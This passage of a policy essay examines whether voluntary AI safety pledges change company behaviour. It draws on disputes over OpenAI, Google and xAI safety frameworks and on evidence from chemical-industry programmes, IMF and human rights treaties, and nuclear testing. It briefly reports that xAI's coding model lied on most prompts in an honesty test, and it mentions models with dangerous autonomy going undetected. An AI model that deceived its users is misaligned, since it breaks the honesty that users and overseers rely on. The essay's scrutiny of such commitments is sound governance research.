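Even if OpenAI described its original intention correctly, its interpretation weakens the rule. A model could have the dangerous kind of autonomy and go on sale without the safeguards because OpenAI had no reliable way to detect it. A more cautious company would assume a model might have this autonomy until tests or other evidence showed otherwise.

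**Google and Deep Think.** On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before answering. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

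The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A Google spokesperson said that the updated Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the Midas Project asked again, Google added that "additional safety evaluations" had shown it could safely release the update. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, and Google published a separate model card for it, a document that describes the model and its safety tests. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

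That inference rests on timing and test scores, so it may be wrong. But Google's first answer is weak even if the underlying model was the old one, because the rule covers an increase in performance whatever its cause. Its second answer is stronger, because if Google did run new evaluations before the launch, it may have kept its promise to evaluate, even though it published nothing outsiders could check.

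**xAI and Grok Code Fast 1.** In a framework published in August 2025, xAI pledged not to deploy any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding.

Gallagher objects that coding models often act on a user's behalf, so losing control of one could be more dangerous than losing control of a chatbot. Whether xAI broke its commitment depends on whether its framework exempted coding models, and the rule as Gallagher reports it does not. However, according to METR's survey, the framework describes its thresholds and procedures as ones that xAI "may utilize", which gives the company some room to ignore them.

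xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 per cent, just inside the limit. Perhaps the company worked on the model until it passed, in which case the rule had some effect. But the model might have scored 49 per cent anyway, and a developer can also train a model to do well on a particular test without making it more honest elsewhere.

The case against xAI is the strongest of the three because anyone can compare 71.9 with 50. The company's promise was also the most precise. If xAI had promised only to "take honesty into account", nobody could have shown that it broke its word. A tally of known breaches will therefore tend to make companies with precise frameworks look worse than companies with vague ones.

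Gallagher's organisation has an interest in finding violations, and some of her conclusions are debatable. As she points out, no independent body can settle such disputes before a model is released. In each case, the company interpreted its own rule when it had a product ready to sell.

### Did the pledges make a difference?

Wang and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the White House pledge changed what its signatories did. They scored each company only once, so there is no earlier score to compare with. Their automated searches also covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, about half a year before the first companies signed, so some points could be for things a company was already doing.

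The Seoul commitments allow a rough before-and-after comparison. METR's first survey of safety frameworks, in August 2024, covered only three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its list after the February 2025 deadline also included Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI, if xAI's draft counts. The deadline probably explains some of the increase, since seven signatories are unlikely to have decided independently to publish in that period, and critics can easily notice a missing document.

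The pledge may not explain all of the increase in published safety frameworks. Once the leading developers had frameworks, others could copy them, and companies also had reason to prepare for regulation. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The increase in documents is also little evidence that any company tested its models more carefully or delayed a release.

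Another approach is to compare companies that signed at Seoul with companies that did not. The nine companies in the 2026 index include two that never signed:

| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a framework by June 2026 | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 1.32 |
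| Z.ai | Yes | No | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | 0.33 |

The signatories average 1.45 and the other two companies 0.67, but most of this gap comes from the top three signatories. Without them, the signatories' average falls to about 0.8. Signing may not explain their high scores, because all three already had frameworks in August 2024, and Anthropic had published its own eight months before Seoul. Part of the remaining gap may be circular, because signing the Seoul commitments is itself one of the 37 indicators.

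Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are the most closely matched companies in the table, since both are Chinese and work under the same national rules. Z.ai signed at Seoul and Alibaba did not, yet neither has published a framework, and their scores are almost identical. On this evidence, signing made no visible difference to Z.ai, but one pair can't settle the question. The companies that didn't sign at Seoul may also have made similar promises elsewhere. METR points to research on a set of Chinese safety commitments that mirror the Seoul ones and involve DeepSeek, among other companies. If the non-signers did make similar promises, the table could show little difference between the two groups even if both pledges worked.

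## Have voluntary pledges changed conduct in other industries?

Researchers comparing companies that signed voluntary pledges with similar companies that did not have usually found little sign that the pledges improved conduct, though there are exceptions. Much of the best evidence comes from American pollution programmes. Since 1987, factories that handle large amounts of listed toxic chemicals have had to report their emissions to the Toxic Release Inventory, an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) database. Researchers can therefore track thousands of factories, inside and outside a programme, without relying on what companies choose to publish.

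### Responsible Care

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes of practice that every member had to adopt.

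The codes required companies to take certain actions but did not set results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for instance, required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and let each company decide how large the reduction should be. Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check these assessments. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked.

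King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity because the inventory covers substances ranging from chlorine gas to food colouring. They estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that level. They counted a firm as improving if its average score fell from one year to the next.

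The firms that joined were larger and better known than the others and polluted more than was normal for their line of business. After adjusting for these differences, King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members from 1990 on. The gap was 0.045 points a year, about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes.

Members may also have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture, so King and Lenox used a fixed-effects model, which compares each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. The gap was then no longer statistically significant. But most members had joined at the start, so this test depended on the few firms that joined or left later, and its estimates were imprecise. At the firm level, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from members improving about 0.15 points a year more slowly to 0.01 points a year faster,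 which suggests that any benefit was very small.

King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. After 1989, the yearly rate of emissions reduction increased by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 points among members. This difference remained significant in the fixed-effects model.

One explanation is that the programme protected its members from scrutiny and blame. King and Lenox describe how a shared standard can act as a "smoke screen". Outsiders could learn something about companies if each responded to public pressure in its own way, but poor performers are harder to identify when every company has joined the same programme. Membership could also help a company argue after an accident that it had followed accepted practice.

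King and Lenox suggest another explanation, that Responsible Care drew the attention of campaigners and regulators to the companies outside it. In that case, the programme may have reduced pollution without changing its members' behaviour much. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50 per cent over the period, and anyone who looked only at the members might have credited their pledge. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle, that the main causes were public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

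### Correcting for who joins

Members' slower improvement could still be a selection effect. Companies whose pollution was unusually hard to reduce may have joined to get help or improve their image, in which case they would have lagged with or without the programme.

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of a study Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later published, uses instrumental variables to address this problem. An instrumental variable affects whether a company joins but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. Suppose local regulators force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has already done some of the work, so its Louisiana plant is more likely to join the programme. But the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana. If Louisiana plants whose owners faced such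 pressure at other sites pollute less than similar plants elsewhere, the programme is a likely cause.

They also used membership of the trade association before 1989. Companies that were members then had joined for benefits such as lobbying, and the association later made Responsible Care a condition of staying.

Before the correction, plants in the programme appeared to produce roughly 20 per cent more toxic air pollution per employee than comparable plants outside it. After the correction, the gap shrank to between 3 and 5 per cent and was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. Much of the original gap therefore seems to have come from the kind of company that joined.

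*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), the published version, used a larger sample of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and reached a harsher conclusion. Plants whose owners joined had 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than they would have otherwise. Pollution at the average plant in the sample was falling by 4 per cent a year, so the increase equals about four years of lost progress.

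The estimate changed substantially between versions, so its exact size should be treated with caution. It also depends on the instruments. If Dow learned a cleaner technique in New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana, the New Jersey rules would have affected Louisiana's pollution directly, and the estimate would be wrong. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no sign of this problem in statistical checks, but the checks can't rule it out. Neither version showed that joining reduced pollution on average.

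### Fewer accidents, but not less pollution

The same two economists found a much better result for safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 chemical plants over the same years. Using instrumental variables again, they estimated that Responsible Care prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69 per cent. When they instead matched each member's plant with a non-member's plant that looked equally likely to be in the programme, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but both methods suggest the programme made plants safer.

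A likely reason one programme could reduce accidents but not pollution is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so managers already wanted to prevent one and could use the advice in the safety codes. Routine emissions mostly harm other people. King and Lenox point out that pollution hurt the members mainly through the industry's reputation, which a trade association can also protect by influencing public opinion.

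Many people concluded from the pollution studies that Responsible Care needed outside checks. King argued in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes tend to have pressure from campaigners or government, impartial checks on compliance, and a way to revise their rules. From 2005, the industry required members to obtain third-party certification.

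In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) tested whether certification reduced accidents among members of a voluntary self-regulation programme. Using data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010, they compared the change in accidents after 2005 at members' facilities with the change at other companies' facilities. Certification had no statistically significant effect on how likely or how severe accidents were.

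Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement, and members may already have made the easiest safety gains. The study also didn't test whether certification reduced pollution, the area where the original programme had failed. Even so, the result is discouraging, and the study is one of the few direct tests of adding outside checks to an existing pledge.

### The 33/50 programme

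In 1991, the EPA invited companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed. The EPA set no target for individual companies and did not penalise those that dropped out, but it gave participants certificates and named them in its reports. The country reached the 50 per cent goal in 1994.

This apparent success was measured against a baseline three years older than the programme. Any cut that a company made between 1988 and 1990 therefore counted towards the goal, even though the programme did not yet exist and could not have caused it.

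The early academic evidence was favourable. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical firms and corrected for the fact that participants had chosen to join. They found that joining led to a statistically significant fall in toxic releases between 1991 and 1993. Joining also reduced firms' current return on investment while raising investors' expectations of long-run profit, which is consistent with participants having spent money on cleaning up.

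Later researchers changed three parts of the method, including the list of chemicals. In *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?*, Gamper-Rabindran (2006) left out two ozone-depleting chemicals that companies had to phase out by law anyway, and weighted the rest by their danger to health. With these changes, the general reduction in emissions that earlier work had credited to the programme disappeared.

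Another change was to take account of what companies were doing before they joined. In 2007, Vidovic and Neha Khanna (not the Khanna who wrote with Damon) attributed the fall in participating firms' emissions to a trend independent of the programme. Participants had already made larger cuts than non-participants between 1988 and 1990. In a study that begins in 1991, the continuation of that trend can easily look like an effect of signing.

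The third change was to look at individual facilities. Some told the EPA that they were committing to the programme, while others owned by the same company did not. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) compared 126 facilities that committed with 1,908 that did not, all owned by companies that had joined. After adjusting for each facility's past emissions and likelihood of committing, it found that commitment had no statistically significant effect on emissions.

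The simple percentages in their paper show how much the answer depends on which companies a researcher compares:

| Cut in releases of the 17 chemicals, 1991–1995 | Participants | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly traded firms in the study | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| All firms in the EPA's data | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| Facilities in the study | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| All facilities of participating firms | 52.3% | 39.5% |

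Among all firms, participants cut their releases by 11 points more than non-participants. Among publicly traded firms, participants cut slightly less than non-participants. Perhaps publicly traded firms faced similar pressure to clean up whether or not they joined, while many of the smaller private firms that stayed out faced less. If so, most of the 11-point gap is due to the type of firm rather than the pledge.

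However, the facility study cannot show that the programme failed altogether. It compared facilities that had committed with facilities that had not, but whose owners had joined. If a company's promise led it to clean up all its facilities equally, the two groups would not differ, even though the promise had worked.

In *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program*, Bi and Khanna (2012) found that participants cut their releases significantly faster than non-participants. According to Vidovic and Khanna, the comparison group in an earlier version of this work included facilities whose owners had never joined. The effect was weaker when Bi and Khanna measured participation by company instead of by facility. We would expect this if the improvement happened mainly at the sites that had committed, although managers may have put forward sites where they already planned cuts.

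The 33/50 programme may therefore have reduced emissions somewhat, but by much less than the halving the EPA could report. Researchers with good data on thousands of facilities still disagree about whether the programme caused any of the fall.

### Early joiners, certified joiners and signers of principles

Other programmes suggest that the effect of a pledge depends on who joins and what membership requires. Under the Climate Challenge programme in the 1990s, some American electric utilities voluntarily agreed with the Department of Energy to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, compared participants with other utilities between 1995 and 2000 and found no significant overall difference in emissions.

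This average hid a difference between early and late joiners. Utilities that joined at the start did more to reduce their emissions, while those that joined later tended to take part only symbolically. The early joiners had also faced more political pressure from their state governments, which might have led them to cut emissions even without the programme, so the result does not prove that joining early made the pledge more effective. It still shows why a growing list of signatories can be misleading, because once the first companies have given a programme a good name, others can share in it while changing little themselves.

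ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. To be certified, a facility must set environmental goals, assign responsibility for them and keep records. It usually pays an outside auditor to check that it has done this, but the auditor does not check whether pollution has fallen. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after adjustments for past emissions, past compliance with the law and the decision to seek certification.

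This is among the more encouraging findings, and it fits the view that outside audits help. But a facility that pays for an audit has shown it is willing to spend money, which most signers of free pledges have not. Statistical adjustments may not fully remove that difference. ISO 14001 also differs from Responsible Care in many ways besides auditing, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of an audit the way Li and colleagues tried to.

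The United Nations Global Compact requires much less of its members. Companies endorse broad principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and report on their own progress. Berliner and Prakash (2015), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, followed nearly 3,000 American firms from 2000 to 2010. Members did worse than non-members on the more costly and fundamental measures of human rights and environmental performance, and improved only on more superficial ones. This fits Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling, since members improved where changes cost little and were easy to see.

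Some pledges state a company's purpose without committing it to any specific action. In August 2019, the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, issued a statement with 181 signatories saying that companies should serve customers, workers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Raghunandan and Rajgopal, in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared the signatories' companies with others in the same industries. The signatories' companies had broken environmental and labour rules more often, paid more in penalties and spent more on lobbying.

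Much of this record dates from before the statement, so it is better evidence of what kind of companies signed than of whether signing changed their conduct. A company with a poor record may have more to gain from announcing good intentions, as seems true of the more polluting firms that joined Responsible Care. Later conduct is also difficult to test, because it is hard to say what would count as breaking a promise to serve everyone.

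### The pattern, and how far it applies to AI

Voluntary pledges have changed conduct least where companies could choose their own targets, assess themselves and remain members whatever they did. Companies that need a better reputation often join such pledges. Results were better where joining required an outside audit, where companies joined early under political pressure, or where the harm the pledge was meant to prevent would also have hurt the company.

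Outside checks do not explain all of this. Responsible Care appears to have reduced accidents before it required certification, and adding certification had no detectable effect on them. King and Lenox cite the nuclear industry's programme after the Three Mile Island accident as a success, but that programme was backed by a regulator that could shut a plant down. Checks may matter mainly when somebody is ready to act on the results.

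A pledge's effect is much harder to measure in AI because the technology changes fast and few comparable companies stayed out of the main pledges. King and Lenox compared about 1,500 firms, while only 20 companies signed the Seoul commitments. AI also has no equivalent of the Toxic Release Inventory. King and Lenox, who studied some of the best-measured factories in the world, remarked that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

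The small number of large AI companies could help their pledges work. In an industry with many firms, each can leave the effort to others and hope nobody notices. A few large AI companies can watch one another more easily, and each has more to lose if an accident turns the public against all of them. But chemical companies could often save money by copying cleaner methods, whereas an AI company that delays a powerful model may lose customers to a rival.

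If the contrast between accidents and pollution carries over to AI, companies should be more likely to keep promises that also protect themselves. A company loses a valuable asset if its model weights are stolen, so it has reason to guard them even without a pledge. It has less reason to hold back a profitable model whose dangers fall mainly on other people, so its restraint there would depend more on a pledge.

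## Do pledges and treaties change what governments do?

Treaties and public promises seem to change what governments do, but by less than a simple comparison of signers with non-signers suggests, because the governments that sign may have intended to comply anyway. Many treaties also give nobody the power to punish a breach, so although they are legally binding, they may not restrain governments more than voluntary pledges restrain companies.

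### Do treaties constrain states or only screen them?

Political scientists' most thorough debate about whether treaties change what governments do concerns Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Under Article VIII, a government promises not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign transactions. If an importer has a foreign bill to pay, the country's monetary authorities must make foreign currency available. A government running short of foreign currency is tempted to break this promise.

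The IMF's Article VIII is much like a voluntary pledge. A country can belong to the IMF for decades without accepting it, because a transitional arrangement with no time limit lets new members keep their existing restrictions. The IMF offers no direct reward for accepting and rarely punishes violations. However, once a government accepts the obligation, it cannot formally withdraw.

Simmons (2000) argued in *International Law and State Behavior* that governments accept Article VIII to reassure traders and investors. Acceptance raises expectations, so a government that later restricts payments damages its reputation and may lose business to other countries. In Fearon's terms, the government ties its hands, with markets as the audience.

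She tested this with yearly data on 133 countries, adjusting for economic conditions such as growth and trade volatility, and for how recently each country had restricted payments. In her main estimate, a country that had not accepted Article VIII had an 87 per cent chance of restricting payments, compared with 69 per cent for an otherwise similar country that had. This 18-point gap varied with the time since a country's last restrictions, peaking at about 27 points after two years and almost disappearing after six.

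Other results fit her explanation. Countries broke the rule more often when their neighbours did, as one would expect if investors compare countries within a region. Countries with a strong reputation for the rule of law at home broke it much less often, but democracy made little difference. Pressure from the IMF is unlikely to explain why countries complied, because countries borrowing from it were more likely to restrict payments.

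von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that Simmons's result could be largely a selection effect. The treaty might only screen states, meaning that it admits those that would have complied anyway.

The history of Article VIII gives good reason to worry that countries change their policies before they sign. The IMF usually urged a country to accept the obligation only after it had removed most of its restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the last four years before signing. After adjusting for economic conditions, von Stein could not distinguish countries in those four years from countries that had already signed.

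Adjusting for economic conditions would not solve the problem if signing also depended on something nobody had measured, such as a government's belief in open markets. Von Stein therefore built a model with three equations, which predict whether a country signs, whether a signatory restricts payments, and whether a non-signatory does. If the countries that were keener to sign than predicted also restricted payments less often than predicted, some unmeasured trait probably influenced both decisions.

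She found this pattern among signatories, with a correlation of −0.53 between the unexplained parts. She then estimated how an average non-signatory would have behaved if it had signed. In the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, the commitment reduced the chance of new ones by 13 percentage points. After that it had almost no effect. She calculated that selection accounted for 31 to 95 per cent of the effect a standard analysis would find, depending on how long ago the country last had restrictions.

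Even if von Stein is right, the treaty could be useful. If joining takes enough effort to deter governments that don't intend to comply, investors can infer that a country that joins probably does. The IMF may also have done its most important work before countries signed, by persuading governments to remove their restrictions.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. A government that means to comply may still face an unforeseen crisis, and having signed gives it a reason to keep complying. They also argued that a government might remove its restrictions early because it plans to sign. In that case, the treaty caused some of the improvement that von Stein attributed to selection.

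They then reran von Stein's model with the correlations set to zero, which assumes no hidden selection. The estimated effect in the first year was 13.7 points, compared with 9.8 in their replication of her full model, so correcting for selection removed only about 4 points. Most of the difference from Simmons's original result came from other choices, especially how each model handled the time since a country's last restrictions. They also found that one of von Stein's variables predicted almost perfectly whether a country had signed, which makes this kind of model unreliable.

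For their own estimate, Simmons and Hopkins matched countries that signed with similar countries that did not. They started with 66 signings and 1,634 six-year periods in which a country had not signed. The two countries in each pair had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years and were similar in other ways, including on measures of economic openness that might reveal a government's political will. They estimated that signing reduced the chance of restrictions in the following year by 24 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 43.

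This estimate may not apply to signatories in general. Simmons and Hopkins found matches for only 42 to 47 of the 66 signings, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. In one of these matched samples, about 66 per cent of the signatories still had restrictions the year before they signed, compared with the 31 per cent von Stein found among signatories as a whole. The matched countries had left most of their reforms until they signed, so the treaty could have a larger effect on them.

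Matching also assumes that the researcher has measured everything important. Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, tested matching on simulated data in which an unmeasured trait influenced both signing and behaviour. Its estimates were off by 41 to 145 per cent. They then returned to Article VIII with a different model. Like von Stein's, it allows for unmeasured traits, but it makes less rigid assumptions about how they work. They estimated that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by an average of 5.9 percentage points for countries that signed, and would have reduced it by 10.5 points for those that did not. They take this difference as evidence of screening, since the countries that stayed out would have had to change more.

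| Study | How it dealt with selection | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Adjusted for economic conditions | 18 points, with a peak of about 27 |
| von Stein | Modelled unmeasured traits | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matched similar countries | 24 points in the year after signing |
| Braumoeller and colleagues | Modelled unmeasured traits more flexibly | 6 points on average for signatories, lasting about a decade |

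Some of these figures count years from signing and others from a country's last restrictions, but all four studies found at least a temporary effect. In the raw data, signatories had restrictions in 26 per cent of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 per cent. Most of that 50-point gap would probably have existed without the treaty, and the treaty probably explains a modest part of the rest.

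### Human rights treaties

Human rights treaties are a harder test of whether a promise can work without enforcement. Investors have less reason to punish a country that tortures prisoners than one that restricts payments. Other governments also have little reason to retaliate, because they are not directly harmed when a state mistreats its own citizens.

*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) compared the records of 166 countries over nearly 40 years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better ratings than those that had not. But after adjusting for influences such as economic development, war and democracy, Hathaway found no treaty that was reliably associated with better practices, and several that appeared to be associated with worse ones. The exception was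 fully democratic countries, where ratification was associated with better practices.

The raw differences between countries that had ratified a treaty and those that had not were often small. Hathaway wrote in the *Wilson Quarterly* that countries that had ratified the Convention against Torture had torture records "nearly impossible to distinguish" from those of other countries.

Hathaway suggested that ratifying a treaty can relieve pressure for change. A government wins approval for taking the right position, and if nobody checks what it does next, it can keep that approval without reforming its police or prisons. King and Lenox similarly worried that Responsible Care gave chemical companies a smoke screen.

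Her results do not show that treaties cause abuse. As she pointed out, countries with worse practices may be more inclined to ratify, or outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified. Treaties could also help slowly, by giving campaigners a public promise they can cite years later when pressing a government to change.

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons argued that this kind of domestic pressure is the main way human rights treaties work. A ratified treaty can put an issue on the national agenda, give people grounds to sue and help campaigners recruit supporters. Because governments choose whether to ratify, she used instrumental variables to estimate the treaties' effects. She found improvements mainly in countries that were partly democratic or moving towards democracy. People in a settled democracy already have most of the protections a treaty offers,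 while people in a harsh dictatorship cannot safely use the courts or organise. Hathaway had found better results in full democracies, so the two disagree about where treaties help, but both suggest that a treaty's effect depends partly on whether citizens can press their government to comply.

Earlier researchers may have relied on misleading data. Most ratings of human rights come from the annual reports of monitors such as Amnesty International and the US State Department. Fariss (2017) argued in *The Changing Standard of Accountability* that monitors have become stricter, which hides real improvement. The Journalist's Resource, summarising his earlier work, explains that monitors came to look harder for abuse, look in more places and classify more acts as abuse.

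A human rights treaty can appear to make abuses worse if monitoring becomes stricter after ratification. Suppose a country had 100 cases of torture in 1985 and monitors recorded 40 per cent of them. It ratified a treaty in 1995, and by 2005 it had 60 cases, of which monitors recorded 80 per cent. The recorded total rose from 40 to 48 even though the true number fell by 40 per cent. Countries have joined these treaties over time, so the years after ratification tend to be later ones, when monitoring is stricter.

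After Fariss corrected for the changing standard, ratification was associated with more respect for human rights across several measures. This undermines the claim that treaties are generally associated with worse behaviour. It does not establish whether treaties improve behaviour or whether governments that respect rights are more willing to ratify them. Fariss's earlier work also left both explanations open.

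### Election pledges

*The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson et al., 2017) checked more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. It found that many parties that entered government were highly likely to fulfil their pledges, and much more so than parties that stayed out. No court enforces these pledges, and voters often assume that parties break them.

Parties that governed alone had the best records of fulfilling pledges, even when they lacked a majority in the legislature. In coalitions, a party was more likely to fulfil a pledge if it held the prime ministership or if one of its partners had promised something similar. Sharing power therefore seems to explain many broken pledges, whether or not the party was sincere.

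This is good evidence about whether parties keep their pledges, but weak evidence about whether pledging changes what they do. Parties usually promise things they already want to do, and they can choose pledges they expect to keep. To find out whether promising mattered, a researcher would need to know how often parties carry out policies they wanted equally but never announced. Still, the study gives a reason to ask whether those who make a government pledge control the money and votes needed to fulfil it, since a minister who signs a declaration at a summit may control neither.

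### The nuclear test moratorium

The major nuclear powers have not conducted a nuclear test explosion for about 30 years, even though no comprehensive ban is in force. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United Kingdom in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, but it cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

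India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and then announced their own moratoriums. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, and no country openly carried out a nuclear explosion between then and the end of 2025. Governments had conducted more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996, so the change in behaviour was very large.

It is unclear how much of the restraint in nuclear testing came from governments' promises. The United States had already tested more than 1,000 times and could maintain its weapons with computer simulations and experiments that produce no nuclear chain reaction. China had tested only about 45 times, so it would probably have learned more than the United States if both had resumed. The American government might therefore have stopped out of self-interest, even without a promise. North Korea announced a moratorium in 2018, and less than two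 years later its leader said he no longer felt bound by it. The country still did not resume testing in the years that followed, so its restraint cannot have depended entirely on the promise.

The treaty may also have helped by making tests harder to hide. Countries that signed it built a network of more than 300 stations that monitor for explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air. The network detected all six North Korean tests. A government considering a test must expect the world to find out, although a very small explosion might escape notice.

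Each side's restraint also depends on the other's, so even an ambiguous statement can weaken it. When Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, it said it would not test unless the United States did. In October 2025, President Trump said he had ordered American testing to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions, but President Putin then asked officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests.

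### AI declarations and safety institutes

Governments have promised much less about AI. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries (including the United States and China) and the European Union agreed to identify the risks that concerned them all and to develop policies in response. The declaration mentioned safety testing and expertise within government, but it set no deadlines and did not require anyone to found an institute. In Seoul the following May, ten countries and the European Union also agreed to support cooperation between publicly funded AI safety institutes.

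Several governments did found AI safety institutes. The United Kingdom launched its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, at the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own the same week. Japan followed in February 2024, and Canada and South Korea that November. The institutes' international network first met in San Francisco the same month.

The institutes' funding differed greatly. The British government initially committed £100 million to the team that became its institute. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, and Canada planned to spend 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. By December 2025, the British institute reported having tested more than 30 models.

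The Bletchley Declaration cannot explain why the British institute began, because the government had made most of the decision earlier. It announced the £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, and the taskforce was already hiring researchers that summer. The government then turned the taskforce into the institute at the summit it hosted. Canada announced the money for its institute in April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit. These governments seem to have signed declarations that fitted their existing plans, much as von Stein thinks countries accepted Article VIII after removing their restrictions.

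The declarations also cannot explain why some countries moved faster than others. Australia and the United Kingdom made the same promises at Bletchley and Seoul, but Australia did not announce an institute until November 2025, two years after the British launch. Unlike Australia, the United Kingdom already had money set aside, a prime minister who took a personal interest, and a leading AI company, Google DeepMind, based in London. It declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, but its institute kept testing models.

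The declarations may have had more influence on countries that had not yet decided whether to set up an AI safety institute. Japan announced its plans the month after Bletchley, and South Korea opened its institute six months after hosting the Seoul summit. Ministers like to have something to announce at a summit, and an international network gives a new institute partners to learn from. Either could have led a government to decide sooner. But these countries also had other reasons to want expertise on AI after the success of ChatGPT. The declarations' influence is hard to separate from those reasons because nearly every government with a large AI industry signed at Bletchley, leaving few similar countries for comparison.

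Founding an institute is only a first step towards changing how companies develop AI. In the 2024 tests, the companies gave the institutes access voluntarily, and neither institute could block a release. Showing that the tests changed a company's conduct would require evidence that it fixed a problem or delayed a launch because of what the testers found.

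## Does condemning others restrain the one who condemns?

Condemning other people's conduct can restrain the speaker, but the effect seems modest and depends heavily on how much the speaker would have to give up to behave well. Although a condemnation is not a promise, listeners tend to assume that the speaker meets the same standard. If they later learn otherwise, they can accuse the speaker of hypocrisy, a charge that someone who had stayed silent would not face.

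### Why a condemnation sounds like a promise

*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) found that people who condemn a wrong seem more moral to others, and that condemnation is more convincing than a direct claim to behave well. People also judged hypocrites more harshly than those who simply lied about their own conduct. Jordan's explanation is that hypocrites gain an undeserved reputation at the expense of the people they criticise (*We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, Association for Psychological Science).

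The experiments also included "honest hypocrites", who condemn something but admit that they do it too. ZME Science (2017) quotes Jordan as saying that participants judged them no worse than people who did the same thing and criticised nobody. So the false impression seems to cause the anger, rather than the inconsistency. If this is also true of governments and companies, they could escape much of the penalty by admitting their lapses.

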